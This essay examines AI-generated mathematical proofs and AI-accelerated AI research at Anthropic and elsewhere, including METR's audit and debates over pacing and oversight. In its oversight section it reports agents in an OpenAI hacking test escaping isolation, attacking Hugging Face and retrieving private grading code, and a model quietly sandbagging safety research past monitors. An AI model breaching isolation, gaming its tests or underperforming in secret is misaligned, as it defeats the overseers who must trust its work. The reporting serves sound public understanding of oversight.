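Others ran their own tests. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all the files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Andrew Sutherland ran checkers at MIT, one of which took about 28 minutes to check the whole proof and another about three.

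### How long would it take to read?

A person who read one line of Lean every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 24 years to read 17 million lines.

Volunteers tried at once to shorten the proof. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that they found the final argument made up only 6.6% of the code. The rest built the tools it needed, including much established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean. Deleting code that the final theorems never used removed at most 8%, and the trimmed version would not compile. On 25 November, five days after the original, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues posted a complete rewrite in two editions. They unfolded the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplified it across the boundaries between files, and folded it up again, replacing some parts with new arguments. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and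 Rubinstein and Sutherland each ran checks confirming that it proves the same theorems.

| Version | Lines | Reading time at ten seconds a line |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 24 working years |
| Final argument within the original | 1.1 million | 1.6 working years |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 104 working days |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 26 working days |

In less than a week, the time needed to read the proof fell from more than half a career to about five weeks. The table understates the time needed to understand it, though, because ten seconds may be enough to read a line but is rarely enough to grasp its purpose, and each line of the compact edition contains more. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentions two accounts of the proof in ordinary mathematical language, at 1,155 and 1,687 pages. If a specialist needed an hour for each page, the shorter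 one would take about seven months.

According to ITHome, Claude wrote all the code and documentation for the new editions, and people supplied direction and advice. When Sernau released the editions, no mathematician had read the whole proof.

### What mathematicians understand so far

An illustrated online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into one hard estimate and two transformations of it that mathematicians understand well. The estimate sets an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes throughout very long ranges of numbers. A zero of the zeta function to the right of Riemann's line would conflict with this limit, so none can exist there. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so none can exist to the left either.

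By early December, mathematicians could follow most of the route from the estimate to the Riemann hypothesis, but the estimate itself, the most difficult part of the proof, was still the part that people had explained least. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On 2 December the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz published a six-page derivation of the Riemann hypothesis, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026). Holtz states in her abstract that she does not derive the crucial arithmetic bound, but MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) celebrated the paper as the missing link between mechanical certainty and human intuition.

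Siniša Slijepčević and his colleagues in Zagreb used an AI platform they had built for mathematics to turn the Lean code for the whole proof into a readable article within days. He told srednja.hr, in *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, that they had also given the proof a much clearer logical structure. He described their contribution as a large amount of AI, their own tools and some understanding of the relevant mathematics. According to Root.cz, no independent person had fully reviewed the long AI-assisted accounts by 1 December. An article like this can help a specialist learn the argument, but its existence is not evidence that anyone has learned it.

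Two weeks is very little time in a subject where experts can spend years on one proof. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will probably take years to "explain and distill and reconstruct the ideas for themselves", since they move "only at biological speeds". So far they have found nothing in the proof that is beyond human understanding, but their quick progress has been mostly in the parts that resemble mathematics people already knew.

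### Answers and solutions

On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of liquids and gases. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI said it can, for a fluid under a smooth outside force, and provided a manuscript and a Lean proof.

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that this was an answer but not yet a solution. A logical proof establishes that a claim is true, and a machine can check it. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. Mathematicians used to produce both together, because none could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping why the theorem was true. AI can produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

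Having both a written proof and a Lean proof does not solve this problem if the two differ. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof did not correspond to its written one. The theorem could be proven even if the argument people were reading had a gap.

On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a stronger Navier–Stokes result that needs no outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked that day's results by how well people had "digested" them. A proof about a simpler set of fluid equations was the best digested, because it was written for people to read. The Navier–Stokes proof came next, and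 the Riemann proof came last. The strategy of the Navier–Stokes proof was broadly clear and followed a path that experts had expected, but the proof still needed a proper write-up.

People got much further with a proof about minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length or price that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable that would join a group of towns. Computer scientists had long sought a method that always finds one without random choices and in linear time, meaning that the work grows in proportion to the size of the network. The best earlier method missed linear time by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which stays below five for any network that could exist. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz,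 had spent about two years on the problem.

In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson quotes the three researchers as saying that an OpenAI model generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they then verified, simplified and clarified those ideas. They did this before publishing, so the first version anyone else saw was one its human authors had worked through. This is the most reassuring of the three cases, though the researchers' work began only once the ideas existed.

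### "Last week's news"

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of mathematical results found by AI. According to thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and used an average of three hours of computing for each solution found. OpenAI later withdrew three papers that had no Lean code, after a sign error was found.

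Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Moshkovitz, who had worked toward proving it for as long as Aaronson had known her, told him that the paper with the proof felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics" and that nobody could read it without AI help. When she wanted a clear statement of what one part achieved, she asked an AI model, which put it together from claims scattered through the paper. She also thought that people had a lot to learn from the paper.

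Seven weeks later, on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the question of whether P equals NP. Researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for that question since the late 1970s. The next evening, OpenAI posted two more results. One gave the exact exponent for how the work of multiplying large grids of numbers grows with their size, which computer scientists had been looking for since the late 1960s.

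Aaronson wrote about the dinner in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). He said the Riemann proof, then five days old, "already feels like last week's news". He had to remind himself that a paper on quantum proofs had appeared at all, though it would have been among the top results of its field in 2025. He wrote that the week felt much as he had always imagined the beginning of a singularity would, and hoped that it would stay in "our little corner of the world".

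This is one observer's account, and he admits to being overwhelmed, but it describes a loss that reading times don't measure. A mathematician who needs a month to read a proof also has to choose which proof is worth reading, and in late November the list of candidates was changing daily.

### Absorbing the results, or only reading them

Optimists can point out that people have always understood great discoveries after the fact, and that they now have better tools for doing so. Twelve days after its release, the Riemann proof was already more than 99% shorter and had several guides. Alpöge expects it to become far simpler still, which would ease the worry that some explanations are too long for anyone to read. October's release is not obviously too much for the profession either. If each of the 372 families needed two specialists for three months, the total would be 186 working years, or one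 month's work for about 2,200 people.

But OpenAI produced the release with little effort and could do it again. Those 2,200 people would also have to be the right specialists and drop their own work. Mathematicians are studying a subject that changes while they read, whereas Go stayed the same while the professionals learned. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the prospect of translating existing mathematics into Lean but warn against doing it as quickly as possible. They write that doing it poorly would be more likely to cause lasting damage than merely to waste resources.

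People are also losing some of their say over the direction of mathematics. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. In October, people wrote the prompts and the model found the approaches. The spanning-tree researchers contributed mainly after the ideas existed. In these cases people still mostly chose the questions, but had less and less to do with how to answer them.

Mathematicians also cannot decide when the answers come. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release, complaining that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson replied that mathematical problems are open to anyone, and that nobody could enforce a ban once ordinary subscribers had the same tools. One developer outside Anthropic had finished about 70% of his own shortened proof of the Riemann hypothesis when Sernau's appeared. Alessandro Masullo had spent far longer on a 940-page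 proof of the hypothesis without AI. A colleague released Masullo's draft a year early, hours after Alpöge's announcement. About eight hours later, the colleague reported that readers using AI models had found problems in it.

De Toffoli and Duede would answer that mathematics was never only about solving problems. Mathematicians also develop concepts, ask new questions, connect distant fields and teach, so they can reject the idea that AI has defeated them. This is a good argument about what mathematics is for, but it gives no reason to think that AI will stay worse than people at forming concepts or asking questions.

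So far, people are making headway on every AI-found proof they have seriously tried to understand, often with an AI system's help, which favors the optimists on comprehension. But the number of proofs is growing faster than people's understanding of them, so the pessimists seem right about keeping pace.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

Mathematicians can wait years to understand a proof that a computer has already checked. In mathematics, as with some other problems, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, but few fields have a test as decisive as Lean's. A doctor has no comparable way to certify a treatment plan from an AI system. Lean's guarantee also depends on the people who maintain it. Earlier bugs in its kernel, the part that checks proofs, allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks that until developers fix the remaining weaknesses, a sufficiently motivated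 AI could almost certainly exploit them to prove something false. He saw no sign that this had happened with the Riemann proof.

A proof also has no effect until somebody uses it. If the Riemann proof goes unread for ten years, people will have lost some insight but no control. By contrast, an AI agent with access to a company's computers can do damage while its supervisors are still reading its plan.

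Even in mathematics, though, some results can be used without anyone understanding them. Aaronson expects some of the new algorithms to break encryption that people now rely on. He is virtually certain that AI companies already hold at least one major unpublished result in this area, though he is unsure what it is. Someone with such an algorithm could read other people's messages without knowing why it works, and those trying to replace the encryption would not have years to study the proof.

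Opinions differ on what the mathematical results imply for other kinds of work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI's ability does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so it could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He thinks this includes building better AI, a view close to Patel's comparison between mathematics and AI research. If Yudkowsky is right, AI research could speed up as mathematics did in 2026, but without the safeguards that made that speed tolerable. Nothing like Lean exists to certify how a new AI system will behave, and a company can put the system to work before anyone understands it.

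## AI companies in 2025 and 2026: how much people still see and decide

How well people understand a new AI system before it starts work depends mainly on its builders, and by 2026 AI was doing much of the building. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures.

| What Anthropic measured | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that its AI model, Claude, wrote | Low single digits (February 2025) | More than 80% (May 2026) |
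| Claude's score for choosing the next step in a research project, against a human researcher | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Share of AI research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

Merged code is code that engineers have added to the company's shared systems. If scripts and experimental code are also counted, Claude's share is above 90%, The Decoder reported. The share is based on who wrote the lines, but a person may still have decided what the code should do. If an engineer describes a function in detail, reads Claude's attempt and sends it back twice, the result still counts as AI-written.

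The amount of code written can also overstate how much research has sped up. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) listed several ways this could happen. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same job. It may speed people up more than 20-fold on low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, but that code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Researchers may also be producing code for fun that adds nothing to the research.

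The experiment on next steps is better evidence about judgment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic took difficult points in real research sessions and measured whether Claude could pick a better next step than the human researcher. Claude's score rose from 51% to 64% in five months, which is significant because day-to-day research is largely a chain of such decisions. But people are most likely to choose badly at difficult points, so the score probably overstates how well Claude would do against researchers in ordinary work.

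The rise from 1% to 26%, which Chan and colleagues cite, is the most direct evidence that people are handing over decisions. People still did the other 74% of the work themselves or supervised it more closely. The figure is hard to compare with earlier ones. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, who said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mostly tedious ones, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025). If that survey and the newer measure counted the same thing, delegation would have fallen from 20% to 1% by the following March, which is not believable. Presumably an engineer can hand over a tedious task completely while still closely directing the project it belongs to.

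OpenAI has given less detail. In September it said that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days, but it did not say what share of the company's research these tasks make up. It aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest that outsiders have come to checking such claims. METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

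METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks (those that a program or a language model can grade) about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

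METR then had to work out what caused the acceleration. The usual explanation for better models is more computing power for training, but that was already growing in the earlier period, so it could explain faster progress only if its growth had also sped up. METR had Anthropic's internal figures on training compute in many areas, and it was confident that this was not the cause. Outsiders can't repeat this check without the same figures.

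Ruling out training compute doesn't prove that AI was responsible, and METR's other evidence that it was is weaker. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in interviews and informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had estimated a few months earlier with a previous model. People often misjudge how much a tool helps them. METR's *Featured Research* summarizes a survey of 349 technical workers in which the median worker estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR saw reasons to doubt even that.

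METR found these reports hard to interpret but consistent with AI having doubled the pace. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR made the 80% estimate after seeing a great deal of evidence, but called it substantially uncertain.

In an essay posted on 28 November, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that AI's share is below half. He distinguishes the computing power that trains a model from the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which METR's finding about training does not cover. If AI makes researchers more productive, he argued, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. He used a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

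software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (experiment computing power)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labor and the company doubles its computing power for experiments to match, progress doubles. The extra labor alone would raise progress by only 46%, because 2^0.55 is about 1.46. On a logarithmic scale, labor contributes 55% of the doubling and computing power 45%. If METR's 80% divides in the same way, AI's direct share falls to 44%.

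Tadepalli's distinction is sound, but the size of his correction depends on how far Anthropic acted on that incentive. Someone could also argue that AI is still the underlying cause, because the company bought the extra computing power only after AI had made it worth buying. The distinction matters more for what happens next, because if the loop needs more chips every round, people have more time and governments could restrict the chips.

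Applied to the employees' estimates, the formula implies that twelve times the labor with the same computing power would make software progress almost four times as fast. METR's estimate of about twice as fast covers progress in capabilities as a whole, including the part that comes from larger training runs, so the two figures don't strictly conflict. Still, they fit together more easily if employees are overestimating.

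### What outsiders could not see

Anthropic had the right to remove any private information before METR published. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi. METR could still reveal that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. METR reported seeing no sign of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but acknowledged that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

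Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show competitors how to go faster. The concern about competitors is serious, because an audit that helped everyone accelerate would defeat its purpose. But METR wrote in its report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* translates into German, that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

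An earlier episode shows what outsiders can miss without such access. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had sped up its research substantially, but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

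METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also examined whether the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. It published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. By then, according to the Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October.

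Those dates are rare evidence of the actual time between model generations, and they suggest it is one to two months. The models may differ in size and purpose, though, and outsiders don't know how much each one helped to build the next. If that interval is typical, an investigation as thorough as METR's can't finish before the model it examines has a successor.

### What the public record shows

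Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked public results for signs that progress is accelerating. It fitted several kinds of curve to data from 2023 onward and compared how well each predicted scores it had held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures. But two straight lines fit all three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

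A feedback loop should produce a line that keeps getting steeper. Two straight lines look more like a change of method, in which researchers found a better way to train models and then made steady progress with it. Reasoning models also arrived partway through METR's baseline period, so some of the doubling METR found at Anthropic may be a late effect of that change.

In September, Epoch AI calculated that the best score on its index had been rising about 14 points a year for two years. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, and Epoch AI judged this to be ahead of the trend. This is consistent with an acceleration, but a single record is weak evidence of one. Earlier in 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have begun an acceleration with its model Mythos,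 but that Mythos was one data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not sustain.

METR's work partly addresses Todd's doubt about training compute, at least for Anthropic, but it doesn't settle why Anthropic differs from the wider field. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, and its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

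The public trend also leaves out the models that companies keep internal, so the best public evidence is the most out of date, although it is the easiest for outsiders to check. As thezvi points out, someone who looks only at released models can argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same. That argument is much harder to defend once Anthropic's internal models are included.

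### A feedback loop or ordinary tools

People can accept all these figures and still disagree about what they mean. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 for researchers, forecasters and policy experts. To some observers, AI's growing part in AI research looks like the start of the loop that Good described, while to others it looks like earlier improvements in tools, such as the move from machine code to modern programming languages or from paper to spreadsheets.

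Participants kept talking past one another because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- AI does a growing share of the research and multiplies people's productivity by 10, then 100, then 1,000. Each bottleneck soon gives way, and people's involvement and understanding fall toward zero.
- AI does a growing share of the research, but the results are too small to sustain further gains, and capabilities level off fairly early.
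- AI automates some tasks, such as writing code, but not others, such as devising new research programs. The remaining human tasks set the pace, which stays manageable.
- AI automates some tasks, but researchers keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research may go very fast, with people still central to it.

Toner and colleagues found that new evidence may not settle whether AI progress will be fast or slow, because each side can explain away what it didn't expect. In 2025, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of a deep limit on general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software that would soon be fixed. Those who expected slow progress could also dismiss rapid automation of coding because coding tasks are unusually easy to describe and check.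 They could dismiss METR's result for the same reason, since it concerns well-specified tasks and METR was unsure how far it extends to messier ones.

The spreadsheet comparison has nonetheless become hard to defend, because spreadsheets don't choose the next experiment or do a quarter of a department's work with only high-level supervision from people. But the idea that people remain central fits the evidence well so far. METR heard that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, and according to McCandlish's summary of its view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

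Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could give a model the judgment for major new ideas, The Decoder reports. The company also argues that such ideas are years apart, that most progress between them is incremental, and that automating the incremental work would be enough for a compounding acceleration. If so, people could keep the most creative part of the research but no longer follow most of the work.

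Warning that AI research is about to be fully automated might come late. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering, through running experiments and having ideas, to setting strategy. In 2025 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warned that little evidence of progress there might appear until shortly before AI could do everything. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and suggests that Claude might lead the company's research by mid-2027. The trend behind that projection is short and could speed up or slow down.

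### Whether people noticed

People can direct AI systems only if they know what those systems are doing. Toner and colleagues write that researchers could in principle closely oversee everything AI contributes to their work, but in practice already found it hard to understand the systems' output fully. Faster research would leave them less time to review that output and fewer results in a form people can read. Reviewers may also become less skilled. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, many engineers worried about losing the deeper skills of writing and critiquing code, which they need to check AI's code.

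In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI also reported that on 19 July five agents had built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers, change the test's settings and retrieve private grading code.

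The incident is a clear case of people failing to keep pace with systems they could understand. The agents were trying to find out how a test was scored, an ordinary goal that investigators could reconstruct from the records, but they did so only after the break-in. OpenAI's designers had also wrongly expected the isolation to hold, though it was supposed to protect everyone until people understood what the agents were doing.

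One incident in a hacking test can't show how often agents get past their supervisors in ordinary work. The agents' task was to attack computers, so an attack was more likely than it would be among agents writing training code. Less dramatic failures may be harder to spot. In November, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

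No team of people can read everything that hundreds of agents write. Dawn Song, a computer scientist and one of Chan's co-authors, has said that people now need AI to watch AI, which is probably true. A person who relies on an AI monitor sees only the cases it flags and has to trust it about the rest. People can test whether that trust is justified by planting known misbehavior and counting how much of it the monitor catches. METR has tried an evaluation of this kind, which also measures how well agents can evade the monitors. The oversight experiments described earlier suggest that catching misbehavior gets harder as the gap between monitor and agent widens, so a monitor that does well against today's agents may do worse against more capable ones.

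### Attempts to set the pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry in September to slow down enough for safety work to catch up. On 30 November, in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied by January.

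Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of its length. This is probably partly because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay and its competitors continue all their work. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain inputs, but even if it is several times too low, the delay gives society very little extra time. The delay may do more for security inside Anthropic, which was its stated purpose.

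Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not let the model do research on future models, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

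A mandatory wait, like the two-week human review in the earlier example, sets a minimum generation time. The table below shows the most generations a company could complete in a year if building each one took no time, and how much capability would grow if each were twice as capable as the last.

| Wait before a new model may help build the next | Most generations in a year | Growth in capability |
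|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | about 67 million times |
| 60 days | 6 | 64 times |
| 90 days | 4 | 16 times |

Anthropic's current rule would barely limit an extreme runaway, although it guarantees people two weeks to study each model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would start to limit development much sooner, because it is at least as long as the one or two months that seem to have separated Anthropic's recent internal models. Neither rule stops research during the wait, since older models can keep working.

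Amodei argues more broadly that the danger depends heavily on choices by the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Applied to oversight, this means that human involvement need not shrink, because people decide whether to keep it. A company that can't follow what its systems are doing can stop them, read, and continue when it understands. Anthropic's six-week wait shows that a leading company can choose to do this. Anthropic did not obviously lose its investors' support either, since its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though many things can affect a share price on a single day.

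The argument is right about what is possible but weaker as a forecast, because the people choosing are in a race. Toner and colleagues expect competition to drive companies to automate as fast as they can, even those that regret the loss of understanding. In September, a Google employee said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and between mid-October and 18 November Google released four versions of its Gemini 4 model. Amodei himself thinks no one should rely on self-regulation alone, so he wants legislation. But he rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

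Legislation moves the choice to governments, which raises other objections. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complaining that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control the off-switch. Le Pogam also fears that the leading companies would write rules that keep newcomers out. Both dangers are real, though rules that required waiting only for frontier models would not affect most small companies. Governments are also slow, and in another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

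Chan and colleagues propose first making the companies' work visible, by embedding auditors in the leading companies and requiring reports on how much research AI does, how fast capabilities are improving, how companies divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. They also want governments to prepare to constrain an intelligence explosion by limiting how fast capabilities can grow, monitoring high-stakes experiments with a way to shut them down, and agreeing with other countries to slow down together. Countries would need ways to verify such agreements, and Chan and colleagues urge people to develop these methods in advance.

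Embedded auditors may see less than the name suggests. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised evaluators employee-like access, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the companies have not fully delivered it, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. In a separate assessment by METR, Anthropic also occasionally withheld information it considered too sensitive. An auditor who could report confidentially to a government agency would avoid part of this problem, since the company could be checked and still keep its secrets.

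To enforce a limit on capability growth, an inspector would also have to measure that growth well enough to defend the result against a company's lawyers. Enforcing a waiting period would take only a calendar and a record of which models did which work. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with more data than any outsider had seen before, and thought progress might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

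## What AI researchers and the public say they fear

Most AI researchers, and nearly everyone else, have to form their views on an intelligence explosion with far less evidence than METR had at Anthropic. Surveys can show what these people believe, how strongly, and, if the questions are precise enough, which of the four losses they have in mind, but not whether their fears are warranted. People can be badly wrong even about their own work. METR (2026) points out that people in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points. Beliefs still affect the outcome because researchers, voters and officials will have a say in whether to slow AI down.

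### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, most often because they thought it would speed up every other danger.

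That does not mean four in five AI researchers agree. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI. They found ten more through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from an AI safety training program. They do not claim to have measured a consensus. Field alone devised the categories, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the transcripts for several of the counts.

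Sixteen transcripts contain some skepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds, so at least 11 of the 20 people who were worried must also have expressed it. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

Researchers at AI companies mostly expected to automate AI research by improving current methods step by step. Academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. One PhD student doubted that current models could come up with groundbreaking ideas, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas those are. One former company employee thought the split arose mostly because company researchers had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Skeptics replied that companies have reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. One student said that people who raise the subject in universities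 risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

These pressures could bias both groups, so their disagreement doesn't show who is right. The figures Anthropic has published since then favor the company researchers' view of the near term. The academics' point about groundbreaking ideas is still unresolved.

Participants largely agreed that AI would progress from coding assistant to collaborator to a system that runs whole research projects, but they disagreed on the dates. One company researcher assumed that the length of tasks AI could complete would keep doubling every four months. Going from an hour or two to a 40-hour project would take about five doublings, or 20 months, which points to spring 2027. OpenAI's report of days-long tasks in September 2026 suggests that the guess was plausible.

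Field and colleagues give two figures on secrecy that don't match. In their abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies and governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for themselves. In the body of the paper, 20 participants addressed the question clearly. Half of them expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government. The second count is better documented. Those who expected secrecy argued that releasing a model would help competitors and that scarce computing power would be more useful for research than for serving customers. Others argued that companies need the revenue. In 2026, Anthropic sold some models and kept others internal, which fits both arguments.

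Seventeen transcripts also contain what Field and colleagues call "adaptation lag", the fear that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it. Because the category combines understanding and control, the count doesn't show which loss worried people more. The interview script may have encouraged this answer, since it defined an intelligence explosion as growth in capabilities "beyond our comprehension" that eventually needs no human intervention.

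One company researcher distinguished comprehension from other concerns. The researcher would see it as a milestone if an AI achieved things it could not explain to people even by trying its very best, much as a ten-year-old can't follow how today's language models work. Deutsch's argument is meant to rule out this possibility.

### Larger surveys and forecasters

The best-known warnings are signed statements. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports one from some of AI's pioneers. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, reprinted another in his newsletter. That statement warns that progress may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatures show that some very knowledgeable people take the danger seriously, but not how many of their colleagues would refuse to sign.

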